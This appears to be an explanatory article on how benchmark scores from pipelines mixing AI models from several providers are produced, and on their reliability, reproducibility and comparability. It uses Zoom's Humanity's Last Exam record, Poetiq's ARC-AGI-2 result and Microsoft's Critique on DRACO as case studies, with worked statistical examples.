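# Benchmark results from pipelines that mix AI models from different providers: reliability, reproducibility and reporting

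## What a mixed pipeline is and how its parts produce one score

A mixed pipeline is a software system that sends different parts of one task to AI models from more than one provider. A provider is a company that trains a model and offers it to others. Mixed pipelines are a kind of compound AI system, which *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) defines as large language models joined to external components such as search tools and orchestrators (programs that decide what runs next). The search company Perplexity sells a mixed pipeline called Computer. It drew on 19 models at its launch in February 2026, according to *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* (Goldman, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 handled orchestration and coding, Google's Gemini did deep research, xAI's Grok took light tasks where speed mattered, and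 OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 did wide searches.

A user of such a product receives one answer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. It gives the whole system one score, but the score depends on every model in the chain and on the program that connects them.

### One question, four models

In a small invented pipeline, the planner, a model from provider A, breaks a question into steps. The searcher, which looks things up, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone with the hardware can download its trained parameters (the weights) and run it. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call a model open-weight only if it also comes with a full account of its architecture and working code. They call a model closed when outsiders can only send it text and read the reply. The pipeline's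 owner has no suitable hardware for the searcher, so pays a host to run it. A host is a company that runs a model on its own machines and sells access, and many hosts can offer the same open-weight model.

A writer model from provider B turns the findings into an answer. A language model from provider C, called the judge model, then grades that answer. Each model runs inside a harness, a program that controls what input the model receives, which tools it can call and when it stops.

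A benchmark might include this question from *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025): who was older, Emperor Wu of Han or "Emperor Caesar", and by how many years? The harness sends the question to the planner, which returns a plan with two look-ups and a subtraction. The searcher finds the two birth years, 156 BC for Wu and 100 BC for Julius Caesar. The writer answers that Wu was older by 56 years. The judge model compares this with the benchmark's reference answer and returns "correct", and the harness records a 1. The benchmark score is the average of these ones and zeros over all questions.

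Julius Caesar never held the title of emperor, however, so a planner might reasonably take "Emperor Caesar" to mean Augustus, who was born in 63 BC. Even if the searcher and the writer then made no mistakes, the pipeline would answer 93 years and score zero. It would also score zero if the searcher misread a web page or if the judge model marked a correct answer wrong.

### Model names and routes

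The pipeline's configuration names a model for each role, using either a snapshot name or an alias. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually with a date or version number in its name. An alias is a name, such as one ending in "latest", that the provider can point at a new snapshot. A name's form doesn't reliably show which kind it is. For example, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. In July 2026, the alias `gpt-5.6` pointed to the model `gpt-5.6-sol`, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. If OpenAI pointed the alias at another model, pipelines that use it would switch models without any change to their code.

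A placeholder is a slot in the configuration for a model name. The program fills it at run time from a setting, an environment variable (a value stored on the machine, outside the program) or a default. Two people can therefore run identical code with different planners.

A gateway is a service that forwards each of a pipeline's requests to one of several hosts, so the look-ups for Wu and Caesar may run on different companies' machines. A fallback is a rule that sends a request to a second model when the first refuses or fails, or when a filter blocks the request.

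Version drift is a change in a hosted model's behaviour while the user's code and the model's name stay the same. It can happen when a provider points an alias to a different model version, but also when the user specifies a fixed snapshot. Anthropic, for example, keeps the weights behind each model ID constant but warns that updates to its request routers, safety classifiers and sampling logic occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

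### Why developers mix models

Cost is one reason to mix models. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviews 2,289 studies of systems that choose among models or model parts. It describes the usual arrangement, in which routine requests go to a light, inexpensive model and only the harder ones go to a flagship model. In the invented pipeline, the searcher makes most of the calls, so it is the natural place for a cheap model.

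Models also have different strengths, and occasionally one model's strengths exactly cover another's weaknesses. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage system built for a synthetic test of 100 questions. The first stage had to find one entry in a table of 200, and the second had to solve the sum in it, which included a comparison that is easy to get wrong, whether 10.9 is greater than 10.11. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the entry but got the comparison wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved the sum but often fetched the wrong entry. With one model in both stages, Claude scored 0 percent and Gemini scored 30 percent, the best of any single model. With Claude in the first stage and Gemini in the second, the system scored 100 percent. On TableBias, a second test of the same two-stage system, a mixture scored 100 percent and the best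 single model scored 44 percent. On the study's other four benchmarks, which used differently built systems, the mixture that an automated search chose beat the best single model by only 5 to 9 points. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

A different model can propose a correct answer that the first model misses. In another of these systems, three models propose answers and three more debate them. On one question, GPT-4o filled all the proposing roles and always returned 8, which was wrong, so the debaters had no other answer to compare it with. When GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed instead, they returned 8, 3 and −18, and GPT-4o as debater picked the correct answer, 3.

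The last common reason to mix providers is protection against losing one. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, told Goldman that the company would adapt if a provider changed its terms of access. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions a loss that was not the provider's decision, the US government's suspension of access to Anthropic's Fable model. Mixing providers protects a pipeline only if it has a fallback. A pipeline that needs three providers and has no fallback is more exposed than one that needs a single provider. If each provider is independently available 99 percent of the time, all three are available together about 97 percent of the time. A fallback keeps the pipeline running, but some of the answers then come from a model other than the one in the configuration.

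### Reliability, reproducibility and comparability

Reliability is how often the system succeeds. One run gives only an estimate of it, because scores vary across repeated runs of the same configuration (run-to-run variation). Mai and colleagues found that only 25 percent of the empirical papers in their review reported variance across random seeds, the starting values for a program's random choices.

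A result is reproducible if someone else can obtain it too. Even a reliable pipeline can produce results that nobody can reproduce. For example, if a pipeline scores 79 percent in each of ten runs in March and provider A withdraws the planner in April, nobody can run the same pipeline again. Users can keep an old version of an ordinary software library, but they can't keep a retired hosted model. *When the Model Retires* (2026) states that every request to such a model fails on the shutdown date. Papers often don't identify the exact version of the model they used, either. Dong and colleagues extracted mentions of models from 74,029 papers on language processing and found an exact snapshot in only 14 percent of the mentions of closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

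Comparability means that a reader can attribute a difference between two scores to the thing being compared. The research organisation Epoch AI found that changing only the harness shifted results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. If two teams use different harnesses, a reader can't tell from their scores whose planner is better, even if both teams publish everything and reproduce each other's scores. On small benchmarks, differences can also be due to chance. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the sampling temperature (which controls how random a model's output is) for one model on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the averages ranged from 74 to 80 percent, and the differences were not statistically significant.

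Michaelov and colleagues describe a related "credit assignment problem" within a single closed product. The product may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters and web search, and an outsider cannot tell which of these produced a given behaviour. A mixed pipeline has this problem within each closed product it uses and also between its stages.

### Multiplying the stages

Some illustrative arithmetic shows why a single score reveals so little. Suppose that the planner succeeds on 95 percent of questions, the searcher on 90 and the writer on 92, that each succeeds or fails independently of the others, that an answer needs all three, and that the judge model makes no mistakes. The success rate of the whole is then the product of the three:

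0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.787

Every stage has a success rate of at least 90 percent, but the pipeline fails on more than a fifth of the questions. If the searcher's host changes something and the searcher's success rate falls to 80 percent, the pipeline's rate falls to 69.9 percent. The owner sees a loss of almost nine points, but several different events would have produced the same loss.

| What changed | Planner | Searcher | Writer | Whole |
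|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 | 90 | 92 | 78.7 |
| Searcher got worse | 95 | 80 | 92 | 69.9 |
| Planner got worse | 84.4 | 90 | 92 | 69.9 |
| Writer got worse | 95 | 90 | 81.8 | 69.9 |
| Planner improved, searcher got worse | 100 | 85.5 | 92 | 78.7 |

A judge model that began to reject one correct answer in nine would also lower the score to 69.9, even with all three stages unchanged. In the last row, two models have changed but the score is the same, so anyone who monitors only the total would miss both changes. An improvement in one stage can also fail to raise the score. In the table-reading test, Chen, Davis and colleagues started with GPT-4o mini in both stages, then replaced it in the first stage alone with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was perfect at that stage. The score did not rise because the second stage still failed.

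The same multiplication gives the chance that all the models in a pipeline remain available. If each of three models has a 70 percent chance of still being served a year later, and the chances are independent, the chance that all three are is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 percent. If the owner has stored a working copy of the open-weight searcher, only the other two models could become unavailable, and the chance rises to 49 percent.

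The 70 percent figure is invented, but real release and retirement dates give an idea of how accurate it is. Dong and colleagues list these dates for 46 closed model versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though some of the retirement dates were still in the future when they compiled the list. All but two of the versions last about a year or longer, so a pipeline built from brand-new models would usually still have all of them a year later. Only 23 last at least eighteen months. If a pipeline's models were already six months old when it was built, each model therefore had about a one-in-two chance of lasting another year, and the chance that three independent models would all last that long was about one in eight.

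Publishing a study takes up part of the time its models remain available. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found 172 biomedical papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 of which appeared after Anthropic had retired it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models named in the study were no longer available from their host when the researchers checked again.

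The amount of notice before a model is retired also varies. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, unless there are safety or compliance concerns. Preview models may be retired with about two weeks' notice. The first GPT-5 snapshot, from August 2025, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026.

### When the products mislead

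Stages tend not to fail independently, because questions that are hard for one stage are often hard for the others. If the planner, searcher and writer have success rates of 95, 90 and 92 percent, the pipeline's success rate can be anywhere from 77 percent, if no two stages ever fail on the same question, to 90 percent, if the planner and writer fail only on questions where the searcher also fails. Retirements cluster too. OpenAI, for example, set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for a dozen groups of models. Three models from one provider may well be retired together, so the chance that all three last the year is higher than the 34 percent calculated by assuming independence. Retirements are closer to independent when three providers set their own schedules, so a mixed pipeline tends to lose its first model sooner.

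A later stage may also repair an earlier error. The writer succeeds 92 percent of the time when the searcher's notes are sound. If it also succeeds in 40 percent of the cases where the notes are bad, the whole pipeline succeeds on 82.5 percent of questions. When the searcher's success rate drops from 90 to 80 percent, the pipeline's rate drops only to 77.5 percent. The writer's repairs offset nearly half of the loss, so a serious decline in the searcher looks modest in the final score.

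A stage's ability to make such repairs depends on the input it receives. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, ran two versions of four-stage pipelines on mathematics problems. Each stage received only the previous stage's output in the first version, and also received the original problem in the second. The model and the stage instructions stayed the same. With Google's gemma-3-12B on the MATH-500 benchmark, accuracy was 15.0 percent in the first version and 55.5 percent in the second, while a single call to the same model reached 79.5 percent. On another benchmark, supplying the problem with nearly all its words blanked out recovered none of the lost accuracy, so the extra length of the input did not explain the gain. The 21 models in the study were small, and each pipeline used one model throughout, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to a pipeline of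 flagship models, but the mechanism should. For example, a writer that receives the question about the two rulers along with the searcher's notes has a chance to detect that the notes concern the wrong Caesar.

The opposite can happen when a developer has built the later stages around how a particular model behaves. In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) studied a four-stage customer-service agent and traced most of its failures to the router, the stage that picks the next tool. When they added five worked corrections to the router's prompt, the agent got worse with two of the three models they tried. They argue that later stages adapt to the typical errors of an earlier one, so correcting those errors disrupts the later stages. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Putting a better model into the router made no difference, and feeding in correct router outputs improved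 the results sharply, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that fixing one stage harms the next.

A developer who swaps one model for another usually keeps the prompts written for the old one. Two studies differ on how this affects performance. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts optimised for one model lowered another model's accuracy on a language-inference test by 1.4 percent on average. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 such transfers on chess puzzles helped and 16 hurt. A good prompt can evidently contain both advice about the task and adjustments for a particular model, in proportions that vary by task.

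Multiplying the models' separate success rates roughly predicts the score of some systems. In the planner-and-executor tests of *PEAR* (2025), the system scored about 30 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner, and a stronger executor did not help, as one would expect when every answer needs a sound plan. The method fails when models converse. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), pairs of models solved mazes together. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened the exchange and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, partly because o3 adopted its partner's looser way of describing the maze. In preliminary tests for *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a strong model with a weak partner sometimes did worse than two weak models. Separate success rates would not have predicted either result, so a developer who replaces one model in such a system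 has to run the whole benchmark again.

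## Two record scores from combined models: Zoom on Humanity's Last Exam and Poetiq on ARC-AGI-2

In December 2025 the videoconferencing company Zoom announced that a mixed pipeline had set a record on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Nineteen days later it replaced one of the pipeline's models and announced a higher score. The previous month, the startup Poetiq had announced a record on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, with systems that included a mixture of Google's and OpenAI's models. Zoom published its totals and a general description of its method. Poetiq released code, and the organisation behind the puzzles ran it. Outsiders can therefore check much more of Poetiq's result, but the system the organisation tested did not mix models from different providers.

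### Zoom's pipeline

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam because leading models were scoring above 90 percent on older tests. It has 2,500 questions on mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities, some with images. *Zoom AI sets new state-of-the-art benchmark on Humanity's Last Exam* (Huang, 2025) reported 48.1 percent on the full set. The previous best was 45.8 percent, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro with tools such as web search. Xuedong Huang, Zoom's chief technology officer, thanked OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the post but did not state which models had produced the score. A second post, *Zoom AI* (Huang, 2025), named them as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The score rose to 53.0 percent when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.

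Huang calls the workflow "explore–verify–federate". Several models propose lines of reasoning, then challenge and refine one another's. The system follows only the lines that look most useful, and a verification phase then uses everything produced so far to settle on an answer. A component called the Z-scorer selects or refines the models' outputs. Suppose GPT-5 answered the earlier question about the two rulers with 56 years and Gemini answered 93. Each model would presumably criticise the other's reasoning before the system chose between them. Huang does not explain whether a model, a formula or a vote makes that choice. He writes that Zoom's approach also uses the company's own small language models, but his results table lists only the two large ones, so it is unclear whether the small models took part.

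Neither post gives the prompts, the number of calls per question, the cost or the number of runs. Huang also leaves out which tools the models could use, what graded the answers and how often each model supplied the final answer. The total score is compatible with Gemini supplying nearly all the final answers, in which case GPT-5 may have served mainly as a critic, or with the two models supplying similar numbers, in which case the pipeline may have gained from their different knowledge.

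Another weakness of the comparison with 45.8 percent is that the figure comes from Google's own test of Gemini 3 Pro. Zoom's system differed from Google's setup in the harness and probably in the number of calls, as well as in the added model. Zoom could have separated these effects by running Gemini alone through the same workflow with the same budget.

Zoom's lead was larger on DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark in which a system must search the web in several steps and compile a complete list of answers. Huang reported 76.3 percent for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview together, compared with 59.4 for GPT-5 alone and 56.6 for Gemini alone. The best earlier score was 66.1, by Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent. The ten-point lead is substantial, but the models may not all have had comparable search tools, and Huang does not describe them. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 24.0 percent in the same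 table, although it was within three points of Gemini 3 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

None of these scores measures the performance of the products Zoom's customers use. A note under the second post says that the results come from research and that Zoom may still be testing the models for use in its products.

### How much of the lead could be chance

The standard error of a score is the typical size of the chance error in it. For a score p on n questions, the usual formula is:

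standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.481 and n = 2,500, the standard error is 1.0 percentage point. Gemini's score has almost the same standard error. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(1.0² + 1.0²), or 1.4 points, so Zoom's lead of 2.3 points is about 1.6 standard errors. Two equally good systems would show a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten. Researchers usually want about two standard errors (one time in twenty) before they treat a difference as real. The 4.9-point rise after the change to GPT-5.2 is about 3.5 standard errors, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 2,000 comparisons.

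Zoom's system and Gemini answered the same questions, however, so their scores are not independent. A paired test uses this fact. It ignores every question that both systems got right or both got wrong, and counts only those on which they differed. Zoom's lead amounts to about 58 questions. It might consist of 279 questions that only Zoom's system answered correctly and 221 that only Gemini did, for a total of 500 on which they differed. The standard error of the lead, as a share of all questions, is then roughly √500 / 2,500, or 0.9 points. The fewer the disagreements, the stronger the evidence from the same lead:

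| Questions on which the systems differ | Standard error of the lead (points) | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 250 | 0.6 | 3.6 |

The first row shows the result expected from two unrelated systems that each answer about half the questions correctly. Zoom's pipeline contains Gemini 3 Pro, so its answers probably resemble Gemini's, and the real number of disagreements is probably well below 1,250. The record may therefore be sounder than the simple calculation suggests. A list of which questions each system got right would settle this, but Huang's posts contain only totals. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that people comparing models publish the standard error of the paired difference and the correlation between the scores, which would also have been enough here.

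A paired test removes much of the noise that comes from the choice of exam questions, but not the variation between runs. *evalci* (2026) warns that this variation can exceed the published gap between two models. Averaging over repeated runs reduces it considerably. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that a paired comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, has a standard error of about 4 points, and that averaging over repeated answers reduces it to 1 or 2.

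Published standard errors may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines understate them by 40 to 60 percent. If the same were true of the unpaired figures above, the 4.9-point rise would be 1.4 to 2.1 standard errors rather than 3.5.

The rise is still the better evidence of the two, because Zoom ran both versions of the pipeline itself. It also roughly shows how much of a model's improvement carries over to the pipeline. With tools, GPT-5 alone scored 35.2 percent and GPT-5.2 alone scored 45.5 percent. The pipeline gained a little less than half of that 10.3-point improvement. This comparison assumes that Zoom changed nothing else in those nineteen days, which Huang neither states nor rules out.

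### Zoom's leaderboard

Zoom also maintains a public ranking for the exam, *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, which includes its own system. The company gives sensible reasons for the ranking. Scale AI's official ranking leaves out models that use tools, and other rankings mix scores on the full exam with scores on its 2,158 text-only questions, which tend to be higher. Zoom's system, for example, scored 53.0 percent on the full exam and 55.2 percent on the text-only questions.

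Zoom has a conflict of interest in ranking its competitors, but it links every score to its source, and in July 2026 it placed itself fourteenth on the full set. A more serious limitation is that it copies each score from the developer's own report, so the scores come from different harnesses, tools and budgets.

A system with web search may also find the answers, because copies of the exam are online. Zoom puts a badge beside each system whose developer mentions some kind of filtering, including its own system and Gemini 3 Pro. The badge does not guarantee that the filter works. Zoom says in its notes that blocking Hugging Face, which hosts many datasets, would not be enough.

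### The dispute over credit

Zoom had trained neither GPT-5 nor Gemini, and its announcement started an argument about whether it could fairly claim the record. *Zoom AI smashes the world's best AI models* (Griffin, 2026) quotes several participants. Max Rumpf, an AI engineer, wrote that Zoom had "strung together API calls" to other companies' models for a slight improvement on a test that was of no value to its customers. He called the use of several models "actually quite smart" and gave the customer-service company Sierra as a good example, but he objected that Zoom's social media post obscured who had trained the models. He also thought Zoom's users would care more about better search through their call transcripts. Ryan Pream, the founder of Exoria AI, dismissed the system as a harness around another model and the result as "just noise".

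The developer Hongcheng Zhu defended Zoom by comparing its approach to data science competitions on Kaggle, where every serious competitor knows that winning takes a combination of models. That is a fair defence of the engineering, but Kaggle's entrants all compete under the same rules and may all combine models. Zoom compared its own test of a combined system with Google's test of a single model.

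Rumpf's complaint about openness applies better to the social media post than to Huang's article, which praises the three AI companies at length. In the post, Huang claimed that the pipeline was "surpassing the performance limits of any single model". This claim about the system could be true even though other companies trained the models, but the evidence for it was thin. One day after Zoom's announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported 50.0 percent for GPT-5.2 Pro with search and Python, almost two points above Zoom's first score. Zoom's second score was 3.0 points above GPT-5.2 Pro's, or about 2.1 standard errors on the unpaired calculation.

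Part of the dispute is about manners, which no experiment can settle, but an experiment could show how much Zoom's engineering contributed. If Zoom ran GPT-5 and Gemini separately through its workflow, the improvement over each model's ordinary score would measure the workflow's contribution. Any further improvement from using both models, with the same number of calls, would measure the contribution of mixing. Poetiq's result includes a version of the first measurement.

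### Which Poetiq system ARC Prize tested

Each ARC-AGI-2 task shows at least two pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the benchmark and had members of the public try every task. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least two people solved each one.

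Poetiq's solver asks a model to write a program that carries out the puzzle's rule. It runs the program, checks the result and has the model fix any errors, then combines several independent runs, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). ARC Prize calls this a refinement loop. The method suits these puzzles well because the solver can test a program against the example pairs before submitting an answer. Questions on Humanity's Last Exam have no such examples, so Zoom's pipeline has to rely much more on the models' judgement of one another.

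On 20 November 2025, Poetiq announced results on ARC-AGI-2's public tasks for several configurations. One, called "Mix", used both Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, while others used a single model. ARC Prize then tested a Poetiq system on 120 semi-private tasks, which ARC Prize has never published, and the system scored 54 percent at about $30 a task.

Secondary accounts disagree about which configuration this was. Aigazine credits the result to a combination of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* also describes Poetiq's leading system as a hybrid of several models. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* gives both versions, first describing a "winning entry" that integrated Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 and later a successful solution on Gemini 3 Pro.

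The first-hand sources agree that the verified record used only Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize (2025) describes the system as a Gemini 3 Pro refinement and compares its score with that of Gemini 3 Pro by itself. Chollet and colleagues repeated this in their January 2026 technical report. The instructions with the released code, Poetiq's *SOTA Reasoning on ARC-AGI* (2025), say that users can recreate the Gemini 3 results with the code and do not mention the Mix. The confusion is understandable, since Poetiq had announced several configurations together and its set-up example has slots for both Google and OpenAI keys. Because the verified record did not come from a mixed pipeline, it is not evidence that mixing providers helps.

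Poetiq's result is good evidence that a harness can help. Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31 percent at $0.81 a task. The refinement loop added 23 points, about 3.7 standard errors even in an unpaired comparison, at roughly 38 times the cost. Poetiq told ARC Prize that the same loop brought Claude Opus 4.5 to a similar accuracy for about $60 a task. That model scored 37.6 percent alone, so the loop's benefit does not seem to depend on one provider. The cost also casts doubt on TechTalks' report that the system makes fewer than two requests per problem on average. Two requests of ordinary length would not cost 38 times as much as one, so the reported request count probably describes a different configuration or a different way of counting.

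Poetiq's lead over the previous record is less certain than its gain over the base model. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of the base model that reasons for longer, had scored 45 percent at $77.16 a task. With only 120 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so Poetiq's nine-point lead is about 1.4 standard errors of the difference. Chance could plausibly produce the margins in both record announcements, although Poetiq's system was clearly cheaper than Deep Think.

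### From public to semi-private tasks

Aigazine reports that Poetiq scored 61 percent on the public tasks, seven points above its verified score. One possible reason for the drop is contamination, since anyone can download the public tasks and companies that train models on web text may include them. The Decoder reports that Poetiq had not trained its own system on ARC-AGI-2 tasks but could not rule out that the underlying models had seen them. Poetiq expected a larger drop on the older ARC-AGI-1, whose public and semi-private sets differ more in difficulty.

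ARC Prize has direct evidence that models have learned the format. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC uses. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data contained a good deal of ARC material. They believe this also helps models on the hidden tasks, because those resemble the public ones, but they cannot measure by how much. Every test also sends the semi-private tasks to commercial providers. ARC Prize requires the providers not to keep the data, but accepts that some may leak over time.

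The drop could also be due to chance or to a comparison of different systems. If the public set is about as large as the semi-private one, seven points is only about 1.1 standard errors. The public score may also belong to the Mix and the verified score to Gemini alone, in which case both the tasks and the models differ. ARC Prize now accepts an ARC-AGI-2 submission only if its public and semi-private scores are within three points of each other. A seven-point gap in one configuration would fail that rule, but ARC Prize warns that earlier verified entries may not meet the current criteria.

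### What outsiders can check

| | Zoom on Humanity's Last Exam | Poetiq on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | Zoom | ARC Prize |
| Models | Gemini 3 Pro Preview with GPT-5, later GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Code and prompts | Not released | Released |
| Cost per task | Not stated | About $30 |
| Number of runs | Not stated | One, by ARC Prize's current rules |
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 45.8, from Google's test | 31, from ARC Prize's test |

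Under ARC Prize's current verification procedure, a developer submits a notebook, a program that runs from start to finish in a web browser, and publishes everything needed to run the solution. ARC Prize reviews the code, replaces the public tasks with semi-private ones and runs the notebook with its own accounts. The run must finish within 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000. At $31 a task, Poetiq's 120 tasks would cost about $3,700. Under this procedure, the developer can't choose the best of several runs on the semi-private tasks, tune the prompts to them or leave out the cost. But ARC Prize does not average over repeated runs, so a verified score still depends partly on luck.

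Anyone can read Poetiq's code and see the prompts, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing an answer. A researcher with a Google account could once run it on the public tasks too, but Google has shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so nobody can repeat the verified configuration. Researchers can still run the code with a newer model to test whether the method works in general, but that would not verify the 54 percent score. Zoom's scores depended on the same Google model, so even Zoom can no longer reproduce them, and outsiders have no code to try with another model.

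### How soon single models caught up

GPT-5.2 matched Poetiq's record three weeks after Poetiq's first announcement. OpenAI reported verified ARC-AGI-2 scores of 52.9 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 54.2 percent for GPT-5.2 Pro. One task is worth 0.8 points, so Thinking, the cheaper model, was within about two tasks of Poetiq's system. OpenAI's announcement lists prices of $14 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model writes) for GPT-5.2 and $168 for Pro, but no cost per task.

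In late December, Poetiq ran its solver with GPT-5.2 at the highest reasoning setting and scored 75 percent on the public tasks for less than $8 a task, The Decoder reported. The solver runs the model several times on each puzzle, so a single pass presumably costs less than $8, about a quarter of what the November record cost per task. The new score also shows that the harness still helped with a better base model, although part of the gap between 75 and 52.9 percent may be due to the use of public tasks.

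On Humanity's Last Exam, Zoom's 53.0 percent remained the top score for longer than its earlier 48.1 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 53.1 percent a little over five weeks later, on 5 February 2026, but the 0.1-point difference is far too small to show which system is better. By July, Claude Mythos Preview had the highest score on Zoom's leaderboard, at 64.7 percent. Kimi K3, a single open-weight model, had 56.0 percent, and a newer Poetiq system had 55.0 percent.

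ARC Prize has introduced ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static puzzles with small games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which lets it carry notes from one step to the next. It scored 99.9 percent, at a lower total cost, with a harness that also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

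## A GPT draft reviewed by Claude: Microsoft's result on DRACO

Unlike Poetiq's puzzles, which a program can grade as right or wrong, a long report has no single correct version, so benchmarks of such reports usually rely on a judge model. In March 2026, Microsoft announced that Critique, a mixed pipeline in its Copilot assistant, had beaten the best published score on one of these benchmarks, DRACO, by 7.0 points. In Critique, OpenAI's GPT drafts a report and Anthropic's Claude revises it. The judge was another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2.

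Microsoft also compared Critique with a single-model version of the same product, which is better evidence that the review improves the reports. Neither comparison shows whether the reviewer has to come from a different provider.

### How Critique and Council work

Researcher is a Copilot agent that searches the web and a customer's work files to write long reports. Microsoft's announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), describes how Critique splits this work between two models. The first plans the task, searches repeatedly and writes a draft. The second checks that the sources are reputable, that the draft answers the whole request and that every key claim has a precise citation. It then writes an improved report, which goes to the user. Because it produces the final text, the second model is at least close to being "a second author", which Microsoft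 says the reviewer should not become.

In a second feature, Council, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a complete report at the same time. Another model then summarises where the two reports agree and differ and what each adds. Microsoft gave no DRACO score for Council.

The announcement does not state which provider's model drafts and which reviews in Critique. According to Reuters and Microsoft's support page, GPT drafts and Claude reviews. Reuters also reported that Microsoft expected to let GPT review Claude's drafts in future. None of these sources names a model version, so an outsider trying to repeat the test would not know which GPT or Claude model to use.

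Microsoft has also changed the product since the test. At launch, users got Critique by choosing "Auto" in the model menu, but Microsoft (2026) later revised its notice to administrators to call that option "Critique". Microsoft also moved the planned general release from July to December 2026 in its product roadmap entry, *Critique in Researcher* (2026). The blogger rquickenden (2026) reports in *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot* that Microsoft brought Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol to much of Copilot in September. The post does not mention Researcher, but the March pipeline probably used neither model.

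### What DRACO measures

Perplexity built DRACO from requests that people had sent to its research product, Perplexity Deep Research. Zhong and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 difficult requests from September and October 2025, choosing ones where the user had reacted badly to an answer. Language models removed personal details, made the requests more specific and filtered out unsuitable ones. The final 100 tasks cover ten domains, including law, medicine, finance and product comparison. One task is to identify who designed three treehouses for a 2008 exhibition at Longwood Gardens, using a source from the time.

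Each task has its own rubric, a list of criteria that experts wrote with help from a language model. The average rubric has 39.3 criteria. About half concern factual accuracy, and the rest cover breadth and depth of analysis, presentation, and citations. For each criterion, the judge model decides whether the report meets it. Every criterion has a weight, and errors have negative weights:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights) × 100

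Scores below 0 count as 0. Suppose a small rubric has three desirable criteria with weights of 10, 6 and 4, and one error with a weight of −10. A report that meets the first two criteria but contains the error would score (10 + 6 − 10) / 20, or 30 percent. If the judge overlooks the error, the score is 80 percent. Real rubrics are longer, so most single verdicts matter less, but dangerous medical advice can have a weight of −500, enough to reduce a task's score to 0.

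### The lead over Perplexity

The best system in the DRACO paper was Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6. Microsoft reported that Critique beat it by 7.0 points, with a standard error of 1.90. The 95 percent interval is therefore 7.0 ± 1.96 × 1.90, or roughly 3.3 to 10.7 points. Microsoft also gave the lead as 13.88 percent, which implies scores of about 57.4 for Critique and 50.4 for Perplexity.

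The second number is Perplexity's score with GPT-5.2 as judge. In the DRACO paper's main results, which use Gemini-3-Pro as judge, the same system scored 70.5. Comparing Critique's 57.4 with those results would wrongly place Critique fifth.

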